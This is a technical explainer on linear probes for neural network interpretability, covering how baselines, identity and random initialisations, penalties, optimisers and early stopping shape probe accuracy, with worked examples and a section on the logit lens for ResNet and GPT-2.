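# Linear probe baselines and initialisation: how identity, frozen-head and random starting points change what probe accuracy means

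## What a linear probe measures, and the choices hidden in its accuracy

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the internal activations of a neural network whose weights stay fixed. Researchers use probes to find out what a network represents partway through its computation, such as whether the middle of an image classifier already separates lions from lamps, or whether a language model's internal state holds the right answer before the model has written one. People usually read high probe accuracy as a sign that the layer represents the property. But the accuracy also depends on how the researcher trained the probe, and whether it counts as high depends on the baseline it is compared with.

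A neural network turns an input into an output through a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers and computes a new vector from it, using constants set by training (the weights). The new vector is the layer's activation, or representation, written h. A classifier ends in an output head, a linear layer that multiplies the final activation by a matrix and adds a constant for each class (the bias). This produces one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_D)) for D classes. The class with the highest logit always gets the highest probability.

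ResNet-50 is an image classifier from the family of networks that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). Each residual layer in these networks adds a correction to its input, so that x becomes x + r(x). *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that reuses ResNet-50, lists the network's final steps. The last block produces 2,048 channels on a 7×7 grid, average pooling reduces each channel to a single number, and the output head turns those 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits for softmax. A language model ends in much the same way, with an output head, called the unembedding, that produces one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

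Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, applied that last step at every layer. At layer k, with activation h_k, their probe computes softmax(W h_k + b), where W has one row per class. Training adjusts W and b to minimise cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct class). No gradient flows back from the probe into the network, so measuring a layer does not alter it. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many places at once. The comparison is fair about non-interference but slightly overstates the probe's reliability, because a probe from 2,048 features to 1,000 classes has 2,049,000 parameters, which can be fitted badly.

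### ResNet-50, layer by layer

Alain and Bengio probed a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes. To keep the probes small they pooled each channel over the image grid, which left one feature per channel. The probes' errors on validation images were these:

| Where the probe reads | Channels | Error, in order of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
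| Residual blocks 1–3 | 256 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.88 |
| Residual blocks 4–7 | 512 | 0.87, 0.82, 0.79, 0.76 |
| Residual blocks 8–13 | 1,024 | 0.77, 0.69, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57, 0.51 |
| Residual blocks 14–16 | 2,048 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.31 |

The error falls at every step but one, even though a deeper layer cannot contain more information about the label than the pixels it came from. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal never adds information about its source. They attribute the falling error to networks distilling representations that are easy to compute with. The pixels already contain the information needed to identify the lion, but a weighted sum of them cannot pick it out. A probe therefore measures how accessible the class is to a linear classifier.

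The probes also get bigger with depth because the later blocks have more channels, but this apparently explains little of the fall in error. Between blocks 8 and 13, the error drops from 0.77 to 0.51 even though the number of features stays at 1,024, and the only step where the error rises is the one where the features double from 512 to 1,024. The error for the input is more suspect. If Alain and Bengio pooled the image the way they pooled the blocks, that probe had only three features, which roughly represent the image's overall colour.

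Alain and Bengio's probe on the last block of ResNet-50 had an error of 0.31. The copy of the network they probed was published by the creator of Keras, a software library that lists the network's accuracy as 74.9%, an error of about 0.25. If the probe and the network's own head read the same pooled features, then the head is one of the settings of W and b that the probe could have reached, and training ended at a worse one. The two figures may differ in their pooling or in how the images were cropped, so the gap doesn't prove this by itself. Still, some of any probe's error may come from the fitting rather than the layer.

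A good score also doesn't show that the property is prominent in the activation. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fitted linear probes to DINOv3, a pretrained vision network, on drawn scenes in which they knew every object's position. The probes recovered the 12 position coordinates with an average R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But when they fitted a linear regression in the other direction, predicting the activation from the positions, it explained only 18% of the activation's variance. The remaining 82% came from something else, or from the same positions encoded nonlinearly, which a linear fit misses.

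### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Two probes with the same formula can differ in which weights the researcher trains, what values those weights start from, how long training lasts, and what the researcher compares the result with. Papers often state some of these choices and leave the rest in the code.

The first choice is which weights to train. Alain and Bengio train all of W and b afresh at each layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, instead keep a language model's unembedding frozen and train a square matrix and a bias in front of it. One reason is size. A new unembedding has as many rows as the vocabulary has tokens, from about 50,000 to over 250,000 in the models they discuss, whereas the square matrix has only as many rows as the activation has entries. They also found that a newly trained unembedding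 needed considerably more steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse predictions. A square matrix followed by a frozen unembedding is (apart from a normalisation step) a linear map onto the vocabulary, so a freely trained unembedding could have matched it, and the shortfall seems to come from training.

The starting weights need not matter for a plain probe trained to convergence, because its loss is convex. They matter when training stops early or when the data leave some weights undetermined, and papers differ widely on when to stop. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 50 epochs (passes through the training data) of the Adam optimiser, with no weight decay and no early stopping. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) rescales the features and fits logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. *Open-source framework for detecting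 bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (2025) uses 20 epochs, where earlier work with a much bigger dataset had used five, and reports finding no literature on how many are enough. Each recipe may suit its own data, but a reader can't tell whether it does by comparing accuracies across the three papers.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. The review lists comparisons that researchers have used: always guessing the most common class, a probe on simpler features, a probe on a randomised copy of the network, a probe on shuffled labels, or an upper bound such as human performance. *Excess Separability* (2026) also argues that probe accuracy has meaning only relative to a declared control. Even chance accuracy needs to be stated, because it can differ between a probe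 and its control. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, it is 5% for a probe that recovers an item's place in a list of 20, and about 1.2% for the control probe, which picks among 82 objects.

These choices can produce an entire result. Dani and Liebe (2026) reported that a short round of extra self-supervised training improved two pretrained encoders of brain recordings, BIOT and CBraMod, by 36.2 and 29.5 points over linear probing on a seizure-detection dataset. (Points are ROC-AUC times 100, the percentage of cases in which the classifier ranks a random seizure window above a random non-seizure one; guessing gets 50.) Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, examined the released code and found that the linear probe used the pretrained encoder, while the extra training started from a randomly initialised one unless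 the user set a configuration key that no released file sets. The CBraMod probe also took its features from a layer meant for reconstructing the input, with dropout (the random switching-off of units during training) still active.

When both started from pretrained weights and the probe was on the encoder's output, the gains were −0.6 points for BIOT (95% interval −3.8 to +2.6) and +0.01 for CBraMod (−0.02 to +0.04). The plain CBraMod probe went from 65.4 to 92.0 with the same pretrained encoder and labels. Training length also had an effect. In other comparisons, two gains of about 21 points under a fixed 10-epoch recipe shrank once every probe got the same search over 30 settings and up to 500 epochs. Johny and Sankoorikal chose their corrected probe after seeing earlier results, and the original test set holds only two patients. But when they rotated the test patients on two datasets,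 no positive effect had a corrected interval that excluded zero.

### Two overloaded words

"Identity" means three different things in this literature, and all of them can turn up near the word "baseline".

1. An identity matrix as starting weights. Belrose and colleagues begin training with their square matrix set to the identity, so that at step zero it changes nothing and the frozen unembedding receives the activation as it is. This is an identity start. The matrix then moves, and the reported score belongs to wherever it ended up.
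2. An identity map between layers. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, define id(h) := h, which passes an early activation on as though it were a later one. Nothing trains here. The map is a rival for their learned linear map to beat, and it rests on the assumption that both layers use the same linear space. *One Jump Is All You Need* (2025) calls the version that goes straight to the output head an "identity shortcut".
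3. The identity function in place of the network. The probe trains as usual, but on pixels or token embeddings, which gives a raw-input baseline. The 0.99 at the top of the ResNet-50 table is one.

The identity start and the identity map baseline are easy to confuse because they are the same map until training changes the identity start. A paper that reports beating "the identity" has shown that its learned map does better than no map, but not whether the identity was a good place to start training.

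"Random" can also refer to several things. A probe's random starting weights are small numbers that training will replace. Retraining the probe from other random weights shows how much of the score is noise from fitting. Using a randomly initialised network is a far bigger change, because a properly trained probe is now applied to an architecture that has learned nothing. Random labels leave the network and the probe's training procedure unchanged but scramble the answers, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. Belinkov credits Hewitt and Liang (2019) with turning this into the control task, and with selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

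A probe on a randomly initialised network can score above chance, as Alain and Bengio had already seen with an untrained digit classifier. Kutluozen and colleagues gave a randomly initialised DINOv3 the same probe as the pretrained one, and it reached an average R² of 0.33 on the positions. When they chose the probe's penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance, this baseline doubled to 0.66 with no change to the network.

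### Decodable, but not by the network's own head

A linear probe has its own weights W and bias b, separate from the network's output head, so the two can give different predictions from the same activation. Decodability is the degree to which *some* linear classifier can predict a property from an activation. Alignment with the head is the degree to which the network's existing head can already do so.

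Classes can be perfectly linearly separable in a network's activations even when the network's own head does no better than chance. Suppose class A has activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and class B has (2, −1) and (3, −1). The head uses only the first coordinate, with logits h₁ for A and −h₁ for B. Every point has a positive first coordinate, so the head assigns all four to A, each with a probability of at least 0.98, and scores 50%. A probe that uses the second coordinate, with logits h₂ and −h₂, classifies all four correctly. If the two coordinates were swapped before they reached the head, the same head would also classify all four correctly.

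Real models come close to this. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, gave the Qwen3.5 language models short logic problems whose answers were true, false or unknown, and read the hidden state at the point where the answer was due. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a linear probe scored 0.918, while the frozen output matrix, applied to the same hidden state, scored 0.333, which is chance. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.972 and the output matrix 0.573. Probes trained on random labels scored between 0.304 and 0.341, so memorising does not explain the gap.

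The comparison somewhat favours the probe, though, because it was trained on labelled examples of this task and the output matrix was not. On problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, the larger model's probe dropped to 0.830 while the output matrix stayed at 0.574, so some of the probe's lead was specific to its training problems. Yan and colleagues conclude that many apparent reasoning failures are failures of expression. Their best evidence is a correction, fitted without labels, that adds a constant to the model's score for each answer. On the unfamiliar vocabulary, it raised the larger model from 0.333 to 0.602 but the smaller one only to 0.381, although the smaller model's probe reached 0.661 there. For the smaller model, then, the correction did not recover most of what the probe could decode.

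Other work finds the same gap when a model answers wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the correct answer from about 50 candidates in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports over 90% probe accuracy on sums, including sums that the model gets wrong. It raises the possibility that the probe does the sum itself, since the operands can be read almost perfectly from early layers. However, it favours the explanation that the probe cleans up a partial, noisy result that the output head does not fully decode.

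*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) warns that a probe's success on a model's errors does not show that the head lost the answer. The logits may still contain the information, and the probe does not identify why the model's output was wrong. In the two-dimensional case, we can see why by inspecting the head. In a real network, we need an intervention to find out whether anything downstream uses what the probe found. Belinkov describes one such experiment by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who erased properties like part of speech from a language model's activations. Removing a property that a probe could read with high accuracy did not necessarily do the model much harm.

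## When the starting weights change the result

Alain and Bengio point out that fitting a probe avoids the problem of local minima, because softmax cross-entropy is a convex function of the probe's weights W and bias b. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. So a probe should apparently end up in the same place whether its weights start at zero, at random numbers or at those of a pretrained classifier's head.

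A convex loss does not guarantee a unique minimum. Alain and Bengio want their probes to be optimal because a unique global minimum lets them talk about "the" minimum without ambiguity, but a convex loss can have many minima, which fit the training data equally well and can give different predictions on other data. It can also have no minimum, and only approach a lower limit as the weights grow without bound. Even when a unique minimum exists, training may not reach it. Alain and Bengio accept an approximation because they mainly want intuition about the network, and they stopped training their digit-classifier probes early, using 10,000 validation examples to decide when.

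Training can leave part of the starting weights unchanged without affecting the probe's predictions. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same vector to every row of W changes no probability. The gradients for the classes sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the rows, and the starting value of that sum has no effect on predictions. The starting weights matter when the part left unchanged affects predictions on new inputs.

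A probe with two weights can show when the starting weights change the result. The probe has two features and no bias. Its score is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and the sign of the score gives the class. The only training activation is (1, 0) and the test activation is (1, 2), both with label +1. The weights start at (0, b). The second feature behaves like a unit that is silent on every training input and active on some test inputs, which can easily happen when a researcher trains a probe on one dataset and tests it on another. Because h₂ is 0 in the training example, the example contains no information about w₂. The test score is w₁ + 2w₂, so the test result depends on how the fitting procedure treats w₂.

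### A penalty towards zero

Ridge regression replaces cross-entropy with squared error and adds a penalty, c times the sum of the squared weights. Put the training activations in the rows of a matrix X and the targets in the rows of Y. The best weights are then

W = (XᵀX + cI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix. The formula contains no starting weights, learning rate or stopping time. For any c above zero the minimum is unique, because the penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, including the directions with no data.

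In the example, XᵀX is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, so it has no inverse. Adding c to each diagonal entry gives 1 + c and c, and the formula then gives weights of 1/(1 + c) and 0. The test score is 1/(1 + c), which is positive, so the probe classifies the test point correctly for any value of b.

Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, used this formula to compare two image classifiers. They fitted probes for 1,000 classes on 10 images per class, with targets of +1 and −1 and a penalty of 0.1. Anyone with the same activations and penalty will get the same probe, up to rounding. However, the researcher now makes an arbitrary choice of penalty instead of starting weights, and this can affect the result just as much. The score of Kutluozen and colleagues' untrained network doubled when they chose the penalty by cross-validation.

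Softmax cross-entropy with the same penalty also has a unique minimum, but no closed form, so the probe has to reach it by gradient descent. If the penalty is weak, the effect of the starting weights may take a long time to disappear. This is easiest to see in gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, where the time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. In the example, the penalty alone acts on w₂, which shrinks as b·exp(−ct). With c = 0.01 and a loss of half the squared error plus half the penalty (which has the same minimum), the probe gets the test point wrong until about t = 70 if b = −1, and until about t = 231 if b = −5.

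The guarantee also requires the loss to be convex before the penalty is added. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) use the name "linear probing" for a fit that doesn't meet this requirement. They learn a square matrix W that makes a network's image similarities match human judgments, with a penalty that pulls W towards zero. They measure the similarity of two images as (Wxᵢ)ᵀ(Wxⱼ), so W enters twice and the loss is not convex in W. Swapping W for −W changes no similarity, and the gradient of the fit is exactly zero at W = 0. This probe would therefore get stuck if it started at zero, which is the safest start for an ordinary probe.

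### Fewer examples than features

Without the penalty, the squared error in the example is zero everywhere on the line w₁ = 1. The gradient is a multiple of the training activation (1, 0), so gradient descent changes only w₁ and ends at (1, b), where b is the starting value of w₂. The test score is then 1 + 2b, so the probe is right if b = 0 (score 1) and wrong if b = −1 (score −1). Both probes fit the training data perfectly, so more training would not change them.

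Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the general rule in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. For squared error, every gradient is a weighted sum of training activations. Training therefore changes the weights only within the span of those activations (the set of all their weighted sums) and leaves any part of the starting weights outside the span unchanged. If gradient descent reaches a perfect fit, it is the one closest to the starting weights in Euclidean distance. From a zero start, this is the perfect fit with the smallest weights. The step size and choice of mini-batches don't affect the endpoint, so the starting weights determine the solution in an underdetermined least-squares fit.

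This can easily happen. A probe trained with 500 images on the 2,048 pooled features of ResNet-50's last block has at least 1,548 directions in each row of W that training cannot change. Alain and Bengio faced a more extreme case with Inception v3, another image classifier, whose first few layers have a few million features each. Even ImageNet's 1.2 million training images could not determine that many weights per class. Alain and Bengio kept a random subset of the features, partly to save storage and partly because a probe with enough features can fit random labels, which would make its accuracy meaningless.

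The frozen part of the starting weights can affect accuracy only through test activations that lie at least partly outside the span of the training activations. It adds exactly zero to the score of any activation within the span. If all of a network's activations lie in the same 100 dimensions, the frozen part therefore has no effect once the training set spans those dimensions, even with 2,048 features. When an activation does lie partly outside the span, its score includes the dot product of the starting weights and that outside part. If the starting weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this added term has a standard deviation of σ times the length of the outside part. For a length of 10, σ = 0.01 adds noise of about 0.1 to the score, while σ = 1 adds noise of about 10, which is much larger than targets of +1 and −1.

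Both the scale of a random start and the particular draw can change the result. A researcher can avoid this by starting at zero, or can remove the effect after training by subtracting the component of the weights that lies outside the span of the training inputs. With gradient descent on squared error, this subtraction gives exactly the probe that a zero start would have produced.

In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) worked out how much the starting weights add to test error on average. In their model, a linear "teacher" with random weights labels random inputs and adds noise, and a linear "student" learns from the labelled examples. They call the directions in which no learning occurs the frozen subspace. When there are α examples per weight and α is below 1, this subspace contains a fraction 1 − α of all directions. Let S be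 the variance of the starting weights, T the variance of the teacher's weights and N the variance of the noise. The table gives their approximations for the test error when noise is low and training is well regularised, with values calculated for T = 1 and N = 0.01.

| Examples per weight | Approximate squared test error | Zero start | Start as large as the teacher (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | (S + T)(1 − α) + N | 0.51 | 1.01 |
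| α = 1 | √((S + T)·N) + N | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| α = 2 | N·α/(α − 1) | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A student that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.01, so starting weights as large as the teacher's cancel the entire benefit of training when there are half as many examples as weights. The starting weights have no effect once there are twice as many examples as weights.

The formulas describe squared error on independent Gaussian inputs, while probe studies usually measure accuracy on activations that are far from independent. I would trust the pattern more than the numbers, with "examples per weight" read as independent examples per dimension that the activations use.

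*Minnorm training* (2018) simulated three-layer linear networks with 300 hidden units, trained on only 150 examples. Under ordinary gradient descent, test error rose with the scale of the starting weights. The scale that trains such networks fastest also increased test error, so a default chosen for speed may be a poor choice for a probe with little data.

### Separable classes

Most probes use cross-entropy, where the starting weights have a different effect. If the classes overlap, so that no weights classify every training example correctly, and the training activations cover every direction, the loss normally has a single finite minimum, apart from adding the same vector to every row of weights, which doesn't change the predictions. Alain and Bengio's remark fits this case, because the starting weights don't affect the predictions once training converges.

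Small probe datasets are usually separable, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains that when features far outnumber examples, a linear function can almost always match all the training labels exactly. Cross-entropy then has no minimum at finite weights. Once every example is on the correct side, doubling the weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing.

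Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where they go. For logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes), any starting point and any small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The nearest examples determine the direction because each example's gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so late in training only the lowest-scoring examples still contribute. Soudry and colleagues extend the result to softmax with several classes.

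The effect of the starting weights remains in ρ(t) and stops mattering only because ŵ·log t eventually outgrows it. This happens very slowly because of the logarithm. The direction typically approaches its limit at a rate of 1/log t, while the training loss falls at a rate of 1/t.

In the two-weight example, the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−w₁)). Under gradient flow, w₁ grows at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(w₁)), and integrating from w₁ = 0 gives

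w₁ + exp(w₁) = t + 1.

The second weight stays at b. The test score is w₁ + 2b, so the probe gets the test point right once w₁ exceeds −2b:

| Start b | w₁ needed | Time t | Training loss at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 8.4 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 4 | 57.6 | 0.018 |
| −5 | 10 | 22,035 | 0.000045 |
| −10 | 20 | about 485 million | 0.000000002 |

In every row, the probe classifies its training point correctly from the start. At t = 100 the training loss is about 0.01, and a researcher might reasonably call the fit finished, but the probe that started at b = −5 still gives the test point a score of about −5.4. Under the theorem, this probe will eventually classify the test point correctly, but a researcher who trains for 50 epochs may stop long before then.

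The learning rate determines how many steps this takes. With a step size of 0.001, reaching t = 22,035 takes about 22 million steps. *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels* (2022) uses far larger steps, training its ImageNet probes for 25 epochs with an initial learning rate of 30. In the example, one step of that size moves w₁ from 0 to 15, which is enough to correct even b = −5. But the theorem only covers step sizes up to 8 here, and such a large step could overshoot when there are many training examples.

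Another remedy is to enlarge the steps as the gradients shrink. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for the closely related exponential loss, this makes the margin converge at a rate of log t/√t instead of 1/log t. If each step in the example were divided by the size of the gradient, w₁ would grow at a constant rate, and b = −5 would need only t = 10.

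### Stopping early

Even when the data determine every weight, a probe that stops training early keeps part of its starting weights. For squared error, if the training activations have an average squared size of s in some direction, the fraction of the starting weight left in that direction after time t is exp(−st). At t = 10, this fraction is almost zero for s = 1, 37% for s = 0.1, and 90% for s = 0.01. When s = 0, all of the starting weight remains, which is the underdetermined case again.

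This affects comparisons between layers. Halving all the activations divides s by four, so the probe takes four times as long to lose the same share of its starting weights. If a researcher trains every layer's probe for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate, probes on layers with small activations will keep more of their starting weights and may score lower for that reason alone. Rescaling the features to a common size helps, but the probe will still learn slowly along combinations of features that vary little.

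Stopping early from a zero start is a reasonable form of regularisation. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares it with ridge regression. Both methods shrink the least-squares solution most in the directions with the least variance. In a direction with variance s, ridge keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the solution, where λ is the penalty per training example (c divided by the number of examples). Gradient flow stopped at time t keeps 1 − exp(−st). If t = 1/λ, the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge. Advani and Saxe found a smaller gap in their model, where stopping at the best time came within 3% of ridge with the best penalty.

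Both comparisons assume that the weights start at zero. If they start elsewhere, early stopping shrinks them towards their starting values, which helps only if those values are a sensible guess. Advani and Saxe point out that large starting weights make the result worse even with about as many examples as weights, because training has to stop before it fits the noise, and at that point the starting weights still affect the result.

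Stopping a probe at its lowest validation loss, as is usual, could mean stopping while the starting weights still influence its predictions. Soudry and colleagues show that on separable data, the validation loss eventually rises if the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, because the growing weights make the trained classifier increasingly confident in that mistake. Accuracy may still be improving while the loss rises. When they trained a full image classification network rather than a probe, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the validation error instead.

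### A penalty towards the start

Sometimes a researcher wants to keep the start, for instance because it comes from a pretrained classifier. The penalty can then apply to the distance from the starting weights W₀ instead of the distance from zero. Replacing W with W − W₀ in the ridge penalty gives

W = W₀ + (XᵀX + cI)⁻¹ Xᵀ(Y − XW₀).

The fit now corrects only the errors that the starting weights make on the training data. The minimum is unique, as in ordinary ridge, and any optimiser that converges will find it, but its location depends on W₀. In the example, the solution is (1/(1 + c), b). The second weight keeps its starting value for every c, so a probe that starts with b = −1 always misclassifies the test point. As c shrinks towards zero, the solution approaches (1, b), which unpenalised gradient descent reaches from the same start.

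With logistic loss, the penalty removes the slow correction that Soudry and colleagues' theorem guarantees. Instead of growing forever, the weight w₁ settles where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. If the penalty is c/2 times the squared distance from the start, the probe with b = −1 ends up classifying the test point correctly only if c is below about 0.06. For b = −5, c has to be below about 0.0000045. If c is larger, the probe stays wrong however long it trains.

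An ordinary L2 penalty pulls the weights towards zero, which gradually moves them away from their pretrained values. In relative terms, the weights that the data do least to determine shrink fastest. Two papers that both report "L2 regularisation" may therefore treat the same pretrained start differently, with one penalty pulling towards the pretrained weights and the other away from them, so the reader needs to know which point the penalty pulls towards.

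### Adam and other adaptive optimisers

Gradient descent multiplies the whole gradient by one step size. Adaptive optimisers such as AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam give each weight its own step size, based on how large that weight's past gradients were. The resulting update is generally no longer a weighted sum of training activations, so the weights can leave the span of those activations even if they start at zero.

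The two-weight example cannot show this, because the gradient for w₂ is exactly zero and rescaling leaves it at zero. Suppose instead that the training activation is (2, 1), with label +1 as before, and that both weights start at zero. Gradient descent on squared error ends at (0.4, 0.2), a multiple of the activation. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, proved a result which implies that AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam all end at weights of equal size, here (1/3, 1/3). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly. On a new activation of (1, −1.5), the gradient descent probe gives a score of 0.1 and the adaptive probe gives about −0.17, so they assign it to different classes despite starting from the same weights.

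Wilson and colleagues also designed a dataset to make AdaGrad fail. The first feature is the label itself, two more are always 1, and the rest each appear in only one training example. Gradient descent learns to classify new data perfectly. AdaGrad gives the constant features as much weight as the informative one and labels every new example positive, so its error can come arbitrarily close to half. However, *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports simulations in which adaptive methods often classified new data better, while gradient descent predicted only one class. Leaving the span can therefore make the classifier better or worse, depending on the data.

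Starting weights can also matter for adaptive methods on separable data, although they do not change the direction gradient descent ends in. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that AdaGrad's final direction can depend on its starting weights and step size, even with logistic loss. *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data* (2019) proves that this direction converges for small constant step sizes, and that AdaGrad's individual step sizes converge too. The start can have a permanent effect because early gradients help set those final step sizes. For Adam, Soudry and colleagues give only a simulation, in which it had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

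When a probe is trained with Adam and no weight decay, as in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, the results for gradient descent don't establish which solution it will approach on separable data. Adding a fixed L2 penalty to the loss would restore a unique minimum, which would be the same target for Adam as for any other optimiser.

### How large the effect is on real activations

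When data are plentiful, the random draw of starting weights seems to matter very little. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used 100 random seeds to repeat its linear probes on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, and the error rates had standard deviations of only 0.04 to 0.09 percentage points. But repeating a probe with new seeds can miss a loss of accuracy that all the runs share. If data are scarce and the starting weights all have the same large scale, every run may lose about the same amount, and the spread between runs will be small despite the loss. Averaging over 10 initialisations, as *DirectProbe* (2021) does, would not remove that loss.

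Retraining with a fixed seed shows even less about the effect of the starting weights. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) retrained all its probes with the same seed and reproduced all 7,776 accuracies exactly, which confirms that the training is deterministic, but notes that it did not measure the effect of a different seed. Measuring the effect that Advani and Saxe predict would require varying the scale of the starting weights and the number of examples separately, with the activations, optimiser and training time held fixed. Their own curves for this effect come from theory and simulated data.

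## Reading earlier layers with the network's own frozen output head

A researcher can avoid the problem of starting weights by training nothing. The network already contains a linear classifier, its output head, and the researcher can apply that head unchanged to an earlier layer's activation. This is a fixed-softmax probe. In a language model it takes four steps:

1. Run the network on an input and save the activation h_ℓ after layer ℓ.
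2. Apply the network's final normalisation, which rescales an activation to a standard size.
3. Multiply the result by the head's matrix W_U to get one logit per token.
4. Take the token with the largest logit, or apply softmax to get probabilities.

The reading at layer ℓ is softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)). This is the network's own output at the last layer, and at earlier layers it is the output the network would give if the remaining layers left the activation unchanged. The reading uses no labels, learning rate or random seed, so two researchers with the same network and inputs will get the same score, up to rounding. But it can't adapt to the layer, so it works only if the head can already decode the activation.

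### Residual connections and matching widths

Since each residual layer adds a correction F_ℓ(h_ℓ) to its input h_ℓ, the final activation is h_ℓ plus everything the later layers add. Belrose and colleagues describe the fixed-softmax probe as setting those additions to zero. If the additions are small, or mostly push the activation further towards the same answer, the head's prediction from h_ℓ will resemble its final one. A network without residual connections replaces its vector at every layer, so there is much less reason to expect the output head to work on earlier layers.

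The activation must also have as many entries as the head has columns. The head of ResNet-50 therefore fits only the last three of the 16 blocks that Alain and Bengio probed, because the earlier ones have fewer channels. A trained probe doesn't have this problem because the researcher can choose the width of its matrix. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, usually keep one width throughout. For example, each of the 48 layers in the largest version of GPT-2 outputs 1,600 numbers.

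But matching widths don't guarantee that the head will produce meaningful output from earlier layers. The blogger nostalgebraist, who introduced this reading for language models in *interpreting GPT* (2020), points out that every layer could first rotate its input by an arbitrary amount. Such a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 without losing information, but the head would produce nonsense from its middle layers.

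The post gives two reasons why trained transformers tend to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer unless there is a reason to switch. Residual connections make it very easy for a layer to learn to change nothing. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, also favours many small changes over one large change. A single weight of 1 adds a penalty of 1, while ten weights of 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. These are only tendencies, and how far they hold in a given network has to be tested.

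### Moving the classifier to earlier ResNet blocks

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave a mathematical reason to expect the head to improve gradually with depth. Let 𝓛(h_i) be the loss when the classifier reads the activation h_i. If the later updates are small, a Taylor expansion gives

𝓛(h_L) ≈ 𝓛(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂𝓛/∂h_j,

where the sum runs over the blocks from i to the end. Training reduces the left-hand side, which encourages each dot product to be negative. A negative dot product means that the block moves the activation in a direction that lowers the loss, so the same classifier should do slightly better after each block.

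They tested this with four residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On average, every block's update did point against the gradient, most clearly in the later blocks. They then applied the classifier to the output of each block in the last stage and measured validation accuracy as the network trained. Accuracy rose very gradually from block to block in all four networks.

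Another test used borderline images, for which a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. Near the end of the network, the next block corrected the predictions for a significant share of these images, while accuracy over the whole dataset stayed much the same. We would expect this if the last blocks make small adjustments to an answer that the classifier can already read.

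The ResNet-110 has three stages of 18 blocks, with 16, 32 and 64 filters, so the classifier's input width matches only the last 18 blocks. Early blocks can behave quite differently. In a ten-block network of constant width, the first block's update was up to twice as large as its input, which is too large for the Taylor approximation to be reliable. Removing that block ruined the predictions.

### The logit lens on GPT-2

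Researchers usually call a fixed-softmax probe on a language model the logit lens, after nostalgebraist's post *interpreting GPT*. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It uses one matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and the transpose of that matrix to turn the final vector into logits. The post applies the transpose at every layer while GPT-2 processes part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract.

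The top tokens in very early layers were sometimes nonsense. Shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, came next, followed by better ones. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, the early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". By the middle layers, the model's final choice of token usually ranked high already. This rank measures agreement with the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so it isn't comparable with the accuracy of a probe trained on true labels.

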